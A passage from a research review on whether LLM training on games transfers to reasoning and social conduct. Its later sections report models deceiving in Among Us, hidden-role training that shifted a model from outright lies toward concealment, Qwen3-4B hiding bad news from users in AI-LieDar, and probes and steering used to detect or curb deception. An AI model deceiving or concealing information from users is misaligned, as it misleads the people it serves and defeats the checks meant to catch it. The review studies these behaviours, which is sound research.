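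| Failing-to-Falsify | Chooses tests that could refute its own hypothesis | 6.1 |

The average gain was 4.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.1 to 6.2. The gains on CipherBank and WILT were statistically clear, the one on PhysGym was borderline, and the one on Failing-to-Falsify could have been due to chance. The model could think in both conditions, so the gain isn't just the effect of turning thinking on. Ning and colleagues did not compare training on games with an equal amount of training on other problems. As in the experiments with imitation, non-game material might have worked about as well.

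### From one game to another

If games taught broadly useful reasoning, practice at one game should usually help with others. Meng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Gym-V*, tested this with models that read images. They trained a model on one game at a time and tested it on all four. The scores were:

| Training | FrozenLake | 2048 | Minesweeper | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 5.5 |
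| FrozenLake | 97.7 | −2.5 | 7.6 | 14.1 |
| 2048 | 26.0 | 6.2 | 4.8 | 12.5 |
| Minesweeper | 45.3 | 1.2 | 42.4 | 15.1 |
| Sokoban | 35.7 | 1.1 | 6.2 | 31.8 |

For every game, training on that game worked best. Training on other games produced 26–46% of that gain in FrozenLake, where the player crosses a grid while avoiding holes, but only 9–16% in Minesweeper. Training on FrozenLake lowered the score in 2048. Meng and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to move cautiously, step by step, which does not suit 2048 because each move shifts the whole board.

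Meng and colleagues also trained models on six categories of single-answer puzzles. Scores improved in 25 of the 30 cases where a model was tested on a category it had not trained on. The largest decline, 3.4 points, was on general puzzles after training on geometry. They attribute the poor results from training on geometry to its narrow range of tasks.

Some of the improvements look too general to come from a specific skill. Practice on algorithmic puzzles raised scores on those puzzles by 0.9 points but raised scores on tests of visual cognition by 15.5. Practice on any one category of puzzle raised the cognition score by at least 4.6 points. The models may have learned something useful for all the tests, such as how to give a readable answer, and gained more on tests where lacking it had caused most of their original failures.

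Jeddi, Karaimer and colleagues (2025), in *PuzzleCraft*, found narrower effects inside their set of puzzles. They trained models to rearrange a cut-up picture (Jigsaw), identify a missing patch (PatchFit) or say how far a picture had been turned (Rotation). The percentages correct were:

| Training | Jigsaw | PatchFit | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.6 | 21.2 | 53.3 |
| Jigsaw | 36.7 | 21.7 | 33.9 |
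| PatchFit | 17.9 | 62.6 | 51.8 |
| Rotation | 25.6 | 20.9 | 70.8 |
| All three | 36.8 | 48.6 | 83.2 |

Training on Jigsaw lowered the model's score on Rotation by 19 points but raised its score on nine outside tests of mathematics and image understanding from 64.9% to 67.8%. The gain probably doesn't come from a general improvement in visual reasoning, since that would be unlikely to hurt performance on a simple rotation task so much.

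The prompt explains some of this. On six of the outside tests, the untrained model scored 72.9% when told to write out its reasoning and 74.9% when it answered directly. The Jigsaw-trained model scored 75.7% and 75.2%, respectively. Training seems to have added 2.8 points with the reasoning prompt, but the gain shrinks to 0.8 when each model uses its better prompt. Much of the training's effect was to recover the accuracy that the untrained model lost when told to write out its reasoning.

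Puzzle scores can also be a poor guide during training. Jeddi and colleagues found that, with a standard training method, the model's puzzle scores kept rising after its written reasoning began to support its answers less often. When they changed the training to counter this, the version that did best on outside tests was not the one with the highest puzzle reward.

Other studies report wider benefits. Ning and colleagues cite *lmgame-Bench*, in which training on Sokoban and Tetris also improved results in Blocksworld and WebShop. Liu and colleagues cite *Play to Generalize* (2025), in which training on visual games improved a model's mathematics even though the training included no mathematics problems. Whether training on one task helps with another therefore depends heavily on the two tasks, and a model trained on several games is less likely to learn a habit that hurts its performance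 on other tasks.

### Random rewards and familiar test questions

*Spurious Rewards* (2025) found that Qwen models can improve at mathematics even when trained with random rewards, which complicates the evidence. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so any improvement must come from strengthening something the model already did. Liu and colleagues cite this paper and argue that their results are different because training against random opponents did not work.

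Playing against a random opponent is a useful but incomplete control. A player's moves still affect whether it wins, so the rewards are not random, and the games are much easier than self-play. A stricter control would keep the self-play games but toss a coin to decide which player gets the reward. If mathematics scores rose just as much, the gain would not have depended on playing well. None of the six game studies appears to report this test.

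The benefit isn't unique to Qwen models, since Liu and colleagues found a large gain in Octothinker and Li and colleagues found one in GLM. But Li and colleagues' main comparison trained models by imitation, without rewards, and self-play afterwards raised GLM's average by only 0.3 points. Feng and colleagues, Ning and colleagues, and Jeddi and colleagues trained only Qwen models in their main experiments.

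Another concern is contamination, where a model has already seen test questions in its original training data. Training on games could make the model better at producing answers it had memorised, and the gain would look like better reasoning. The game training can't introduce test questions itself, because games contain none.

Li and colleagues checked the 26,904 candidate problems for their non-game training set against the tests and removed 111, mostly mathematics problems, that overlapped. This makes the comparison between games and ordinary problems fairer, but Qwen may still have seen some of the test problems before either kind of training.

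Newer tests should be less contaminated, and Liu and colleagues report results on the AIME for both 2024 and 2025. Qwen3-4B-Base's score roughly doubled on both, from 9.6% to 19.7% on the 2024 test and from 6.2% to 13.3% on the 2025 test. Qwen3-8B-Base improved by 14.1 points on the 2024 test and 5.6 on the 2025 test. Memorised answers could explain its larger gain on the older test, but so could a difference in difficulty, or chance, since each test has so few questions.

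Private or newly generated tests avoid most of the problem. Ning and colleagues' private games had new rules, and Meng and colleagues generated their puzzles with a program. Such tests are better evidence that training improved a model's ability to solve unfamiliar problems, but they use games and puzzles rather than language tasks. The ideal test would give newly written language questions to a game-trained model and to a model with the same amount of training on something else.

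### From exam questions to conversation

Six of the eight tests in the original self-play experiment cover mathematics, and the other two are multiple choice. Li and colleagues added logic and spatial problems, Feng and colleagues added programming, and the studies with images mostly used questions with short answers. All of these tests score a model on whether it reaches an answer specified in advance.

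If game training mainly makes a model reason more steadily in writing, it may help much less with requests that are hard for other reasons, such as those in *TREK*, where travellers left some of their needs unstated. Tic-tac-toe and Kuhn Poker don't give a model practice at working out what someone wants, because the aim of each game is always the same. Negotiation comes closer, since a player has to guess what the other side values, but the player is still rewarded only for beating the other side.

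Game training could also make conversation worse. It might damage a model's ordinary language, as fine-tuning on chess can, and a zero-sum reward does not encourage a model to be clear or helpful to the other player. A rise in mathematics scores would not reveal either problem. To detect them, researchers could ask people to judge the model's replies to ordinary requests from before and after game training, without telling them which version produced each reply. Including a third version, trained for as long on non-game problems, would show whether the games caused any change.

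## Whether conduct in social games carries over to conversation

Games can also show, or change, how a model treats others. Whether this conduct carries over to conversation is a separate question from whether skill does, because conduct depends on what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. A model that bluffs well in a game can deceive, but it may not deceive a user. A model that cooperates when it chooses from a table of points may still bargain selfishly over a contract, where it writes its own offers and may have instructions to get the best price.

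### One choice told as different stories

In a matrix game, each player picks one of a few options, and a table gives the points for every combination. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. A common set of payoffs is:

| | Player B cooperates | Player B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player A cooperates** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
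| **Player A defects** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

A player earns more by defecting, whatever the other player does (5 points instead of 3 if the other cooperates, or 1 instead of 0 if the other defects). But if both defect, they get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

An experimenter can attach these points to a story about two shops that have agreed to split the cost of an advertising campaign, where each could secretly hold back its share. The same points fit a story about two friends who have promised to help each other move house, where each could invent an excuse. If only the points matter, a player should make the same choice in both stories. But earlier research found that people decided differently when a game was framed as a Wall Street venture than when it was framed as a community effort.

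In *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (2023), Lorè and Heydari found that GPT-4 and Llama 2 also adjusted their choices to both the payoffs and the story describing the game. Adjusting to the story is a mistake only if the points include everything the player should care about. A friend's trust is worth something even if the table of points leaves it out, so a model that cooperates more with friends may be reading the situation sensibly. Either way, a model's choice when it sees only the table is a poor guide to its choice in a particular conversation.

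A model can also score well while behaving in ways that people would dislike. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play matrix games over several rounds. The models did well in games that reward self-interest, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma. But after the other player defected once, GPT-4 defected in every later round. Suppose nine rounds remain after that defection. With the payoffs above, GPT-4 earns 45 points by exploiting a partner who goes back to cooperating, but only 9 if the partner keeps defecting. Nine rounds of mutual cooperation would earn it 27.

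GPT-4 did worse in the Battle of the Sexes, where two players want to choose the same option but disagree about which one. A fair solution is to take turns, and GPT-4 could not match a partner who alternated.

Studies of newer models also find that conduct varies between models and games, though they do not repeat these experiments exactly. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, report that GPT-4o cooperated too much and responded little to incentives in standard economic games, while the reasoning model o3-mini came closer to maximising its payoff. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) gave models explicitly moral stories in which the highest payoff required acting unethically, for example by breaking a contract or violating a user's privacy. No model consistently chose the moral action, and more capable models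 were not generally more ethical. The models' choices correlated strongly with the type of game and with whether the player's survival was at stake.

Players in matrix games also usually can't talk to each other. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, tested models in a four-player Stag Hunt, in which a player benefits from cooperating only if others cooperate too. Letting the players send one-word messages raised cooperation from 0% to 48.3%. Testing only a silent version of the game would have led to a bad underestimate of how much these models could cooperate in a conversation.

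### Measuring deception in Among Us

Social deduction games are closer to conversation because players have to persuade each other. *Among Us* (Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) presents a text version of the video game of the same name. Five crewmates complete tasks while two impostors secretly kill them. When someone finds a body or calls a meeting, the players hold three rounds of discussion and vote on whom to eliminate. The prompts explained the rules and objectives but did not tell the impostors to lie.

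Golechha and Garriga-Alonso define lying as intentionally saying something false, and deception as any statement or action meant to mislead others for gain. A true remark that changes the subject can be deceptive without being a lie. They had GPT-4o-mini rate each step for lying and deception from 1 to 10. Few ratings fell between 3 and 7, so they treated the ratings as yes-or-no labels. Crewmates almost never lied, and impostors sometimes told the truth to gain trust.

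They also gave 18 models a Deception Elo, based on 2,054 games. If an impostor has rating $R$ and an expected score of $E$ against the crewmates' average rating, its rating after the game is

$$R' = R + 32\,(S - E)$$

where $S$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. An impostor rated 1500 who beats crewmates averaging 1600 had an expected score of 0.36 and gains about 20 points. A similar Detection Elo rates models as crewmates. Reasoning models were much better impostors than other models but not much better crewmates, and Golechha and Garriga-Alonso conclude that progress at the frontier favours deception over detection.

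The two ratings measure winning, though, and deception is only part of that. Impostors can win by killing efficiently or because time runs out, and crewmates can win by finishing their tasks without identifying anyone. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) analysed 1,100 games of Among Us and found that impostors mostly equivocated and seldom told outright lies, and that their deception rarely improved their chances of winning.

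### Detectors trained on other text

If a model's internal activity during deception is similar in games and in other settings, a detector trained in one setting should work in the other. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso tested this with linear probes on the internal activity of Microsoft's Phi-4. They trained some probes on text in which a prompt told the model to be honest or dishonest, then ran them on games of Among Us.

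A probe trained on one such dataset, called RepEng, had an AUROC of 0.94 for lying and 0.99 for deception. AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a higher score to a random deceptive example than to a random honest one, so random guessing scores 0.5. The probes also worked when given only the player's statement, without the reasoning before it.

These results could overstate how well the probes detect deception, because nearly all of it came from impostors. A probe might be detecting the impostor role, and so flag impostors even when they tell the truth. *Telling FIBS* (2026) built a dataset that separates role from truthfulness, with 6,464 statements from Among Us split equally among the four combinations of impostor or crewmate and true or false. A probe that detects lies should flag an impostor's false statements but not the true ones. Since crewmates rarely lie, the researchers had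 to instruct the models to lie in that role, and the models' internal activity may differ between these lies and the ones they chose to tell as impostors.

Probes trained on dishonesty did not work on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions, when no prompt told the model to be dishonest. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso suggest that the model was still trying to answer truthfully after reading a false answer, so it had no intention to deceive that the probes could detect. This is a reasonable limit for a deception detector, but a low score therefore does not show that a statement is true.

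### Teaching cooperation with moral rewards

If conduct carries over from games, developers might be able to teach good conduct there. *MoralReason* (2025) discusses a 2024 experiment in which Tennant and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the repeated prisoner's dilemma with rewards based on moral theories. A utilitarian reward depends on consequences and can be the sum of both players' points. With the payoffs above, the total is 6 if both cooperate, 5 if one defects and 2 if both do. Cooperating earns a higher reward whatever the other player does (6 instead of 5, or 5 instead of 2), so the dilemma disappears. A deontological reward depends on the action itself, for example by penalising a player for defecting against a cooperative partner.

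The trained model applied what it had learned to other, similar games. *MoralReason* objects that these games were too close to the training game to prove that the model had learned a general moral principle. A model could pass by learning to prefer whichever option looks like cooperation in a small table.

In the 2025 version of their paper, Lu and colleagues describe a related method that uses demonstrations. They calculated the best choices for a selfish player and for a morally motivated one in a prisoner's dilemma where the players move in turn, then fine-tuned GPT-4o on those choices. *MoralReason* points out that this study and the one by Tennant and colleagues cover only specific games, not moral reasoning in general.

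*Pedagogical Games*, a 2026 conference paper, tested transfer to tasks less similar to the training games. The games contained only numbers and no moral language, yet in the best case the trained model took 35% fewer harmful actions in interactive environments with unrelated content. The reduction appeared only after training on repeated public goods games, in which each member of a group decides how much to pay into a shared fund. It did not appear after training on two-player games of reciprocity, a family that includes the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The games also had to suit the model's ability. Despite these limits, the result is the clearest sign that conduct learned in matrix-style games can affect other tasks.

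Practice on several games can also lower performance in a later one. Madmoun and Lahlou took agents through a series of increasingly complex games, and the agents then earned 27.4% less in a public goods game with punishment.

### Training on games with hidden roles

*Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes training models on games that involve both cooperation and deception. Developers often train social skills with another language model as judge, which is expensive and can reward replies that only look good, whereas in a social game the winner is determined by the rules.

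The six games all have four to six players, a majority team and a hidden team. The models trained on three of them:

- **Werewolves:** two werewolves kill villagers at night, and everyone votes on whom to execute by day.
- **Undercover:** most players describe the same secret word, while two have a slightly different one.
- **Insider:** the players guess a secret word by asking questions, and one of them already knows it.

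The other three games served as tests. In Spyfall, a spy tries to hide that they don't know a location the other players know. In Resistance, spies sabotage missions. In Chameleon, one player has to give a plausible clue without knowing the secret word.

He and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen3 models on winning play by GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o and Gemma-3-27B, taken from 292 games. They then used reinforcement learning, with the model in one seat, frozen copies of the fine-tuned model as its teammates, and Gemma-3-27B as the opposing team. The model received a reward for winning and a penalty for unreadable moves. In the final tests it controlled a whole team. The percentages of games won against Gemma were:

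| Model and games | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, training games | 29.2 | 48.9 | 80.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, training games | 33.3 | 56.7 | 81.1 |
| Qwen3-32B, training games | 42.2 | 61.4 | 82.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, new games | 19.7 | 32.5 | 36.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, new games | 38.6 | 39.7 | 54.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, new games | 45.8 | 48.3 | 55.6 |

Prompting recovered much less. Strategy guides written by GPT-5 raised Qwen3-4B to 41.7% on the training games and 42.8% on the new ones, but the gain on the new games could be due to chance.

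All three model sizes ended within two points of each other on the training games but differed by up to 19 points on the new ones. They therefore probably learned a good deal that was specific to the training games or to Gemma.

The 54.4% for Qwen3-4B also overstates the usual gain on new games, because He and colleagues chose that checkpoint partly for its scores on those games. A second run with the same method scored only 38.1% at the same stage, about the same as the untrained model. Ten runs with a lighter version of the method, which used half as many games per training step, finished with an average score of 45.8%, 6 points above the model that had only imitated winning play. Further training of the main model raised its score to 85.6% on the training games but lowered it to 44.7% on the new ones.

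He and colleagues also tested Qwen3-4B against Qwen3.8-27B, an opponent it had not faced in training. Reinforcement learning raised its win rate from 46.4% to 57.2% on the training games and from 31.9% to 37.5% on the new games. All of the improvement came from games it played on the majority team, where its win rate rose from 40.8% to 57.2% across all six games. Its win rate on the hidden team stayed at 37.5%, although it had risen from 51.9% to 74.4% against Gemma. The model had become better at finding deceivers against both opponents, but better at deceiving only against Gemma, which it had practised against.

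In a wider tournament of 17 social games, the trained models' ratings rose by 39 to 80 Elo points. The gains came from hidden-role games and, for two of the three model sizes, from bargaining. Ratings in matrix games and bluffing games did not change significantly, so practice in one type of social game does not necessarily help in another.

### What changed in the models' conduct

The majority team learned to coordinate. In Werewolves, the villagers voted unanimously in 64% of rounds, up from 35%. Some of this coordination would look strange in conversation. In one game, a villager announced that two players wanted to target Shirley, and the other villagers, including Shirley, repeated the accusation word for word. At that stage, 43% of the model's speeches nearly copied an earlier one.

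The hidden team changed how it deceived. It told fewer known falsehoods (down from 13% to 8% of speeches) but more often accused players it knew to be innocent (up from 22% to 34%). Such accusations are hard to disprove from the record of the game.

He and colleagues rated the model's social behaviour with SOTOPIA-EVAL, in which a language model scores qualities such as believability and progress towards a goal. Goal scores rose and believability fell, mostly because of the copying. But the rated speeches all came from the games, so the scores are not evidence about how the model behaves elsewhere.

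AI-LieDar is a better test of that. It consists of conversations in which an assistant has a reason to hide bad news from a person, such as a fault in a product. Across 290 conversations, Qwen3-4B's conduct was, in percent:

| Stage | Truthful | Concealed or equivocated | Stated a falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.5 | 22.4 | 62.1 |
| After imitation | 26.2 | 27.2 | 46.6 |
| After 180 steps of reinforcement learning | 20.8 | 39.1 | 40.1 |
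| After 240 steps | 23.9 | 45.3 | 30.8 |

Reinforcement learning changed the model's conduct in conversation much as it had in the games. The model stated fewer falsehoods but concealed more information, and the share of truthful conversations did not change significantly. An evaluator who counted only outright lies would have concluded that the games had made the model more honest.

This is direct evidence that training on games can change how a model talks to users, but it comes from a single small model. GPT-6-Luna both played the human and judged the results, and He and colleagues report no comparison with a model trained for as long on something else. The improvement after imitation may also have little to do with games. The model had learned to write replies about half as long, which gives it fewer chances to make false claims, and it may have learned some honesty from the models it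 copied.

### Training models to infer what others believe

Developers could also train social reasoning directly, including theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want or intend. In a typical test, Sally puts a ball in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the model has to say where Sally will look for it. Harder questions nest one belief inside another. In a second-order question, the model has to say where Anne thinks Sally will look, and a fourth-order question has four layers of belief.

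He and colleagues cite a cautionary result from Sarangi and Salam's *Can Small LLMs Learn a Robust Theory of Mind via RLVR?* (2026), in which a small model's gains from such training disappeared when the structure of the task changed. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, Sarangi and Salam's 2025 preprint, gives the details. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on seven combinations of three datasets, rewarding correct answers, and compared it with the original model prompted to reason step by step.

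Training on FANToM, which asks about beliefs in conversations, raised accuracy on that task from 27.0% to 91.5%. Training on HiToM, which uses stories built from templates, raised accuracy there from 44.4% to 82.9%. But on OpenToM, which none of the models had trained on, the seven trained models scored between 56.9% and 61.8%, and the original scored 59.2%. Training also helped little when the answer format changed. When FANToM questions asked for a list of characters who knew something, the best trained model scored 45.9% and the original 43.0%.

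The trained model's HiToM scores also rose with the order of the question, from 73.3% on first-order questions to 77.5% on second-order, 86.7% on third-order and 94.2% on fourth-order, although it had never trained on fourth-order questions. A model that worked through each layer of belief should score lower on questions with more layers. Sarangi and Salam conclude that the model had instead learned statistical patterns in the dataset.

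*TOM-RL* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, reporting that a 7-billion-parameter model scored 84.5% on the same benchmark after reinforcement learning and also improved on unseen datasets. The high score doesn't settle the disagreement, because Sarangi and Salam's model did almost as well on HiToM without improving on OpenToM. The gains on unseen datasets may be stronger evidence, but *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* found that a model could score up to 99% on some theory-of-mind tasks by exploiting accidental patterns, and that questions about beliefs were especially vulnerable to this. If two datasets share such a pattern, a gain can carry over between them without the model understanding other minds any better.

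Reasoning models do better on these tests than the models they were built from. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) suggests that the improvement comes from greater robustness rather than new ways of reasoning. This would fit the evidence that reinforcement learning often makes existing abilities more reliable.

### Whether a game permits what conversation does not

One objection to using these games as evidence about conversation is that they permit lying. Among Us players expect impostors to try to mislead them, so an impostor's lie is no more a sign of dishonesty than an actor's lines are. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that winning requires deception, but consider the game a good proxy for real situations in which deception would help an agent reach its goal.

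The same models almost never lied as crewmates, which seems to support the objection. But crewmates also have little to gain from lying, so their honesty is consistent both with a model that lies only when the rules allow it and with one that lies whenever lying helps it. Results from Among Us can't distinguish between the two because impostors have both permission and a motive to lie.

AI-LieDar comes closer to separating the motive to lie from the permission to lie, because the assistant has a motive but is not playing a game that everyone knows involves lying. Qwen3-4B stated falsehoods in 62.1% of these conversations before any training on games. At least this model, then, can deceive without a game that permits it. A larger model with more safety training could behave very differently.

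The reply to the objection is that deception draws on the same skill wherever it occurs. The success of the probes and *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) both support this. In that study, shifting the internal activity of impostors run on Llama 3.3 70B along a direction associated with honesty raised the crewmates' win rate from about 49% to 95% with one method and 80% with another. Neither method measurably reduced the model's general capability. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso had failed to steer the same model using different features, so the result depends on how researchers choose and apply the direction.

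The probe results are weaker support than they first appear, because the probes were trained on text from prompts that told the model to be dishonest. Both the prompts and the game permitted lying, so the probes carried over from one kind of permitted deception to another. The results don't show whether the probes would catch a model that misled a user on its own initiative.

If models use the same skill to deceive in games and in conversation, games would be useful for developing detectors and for showing that a model can deceive, but not for estimating how often it deceives users. To estimate that, researchers would have to separately vary the model's permission to deceive and its motive for deceiving, in both games and conversations.
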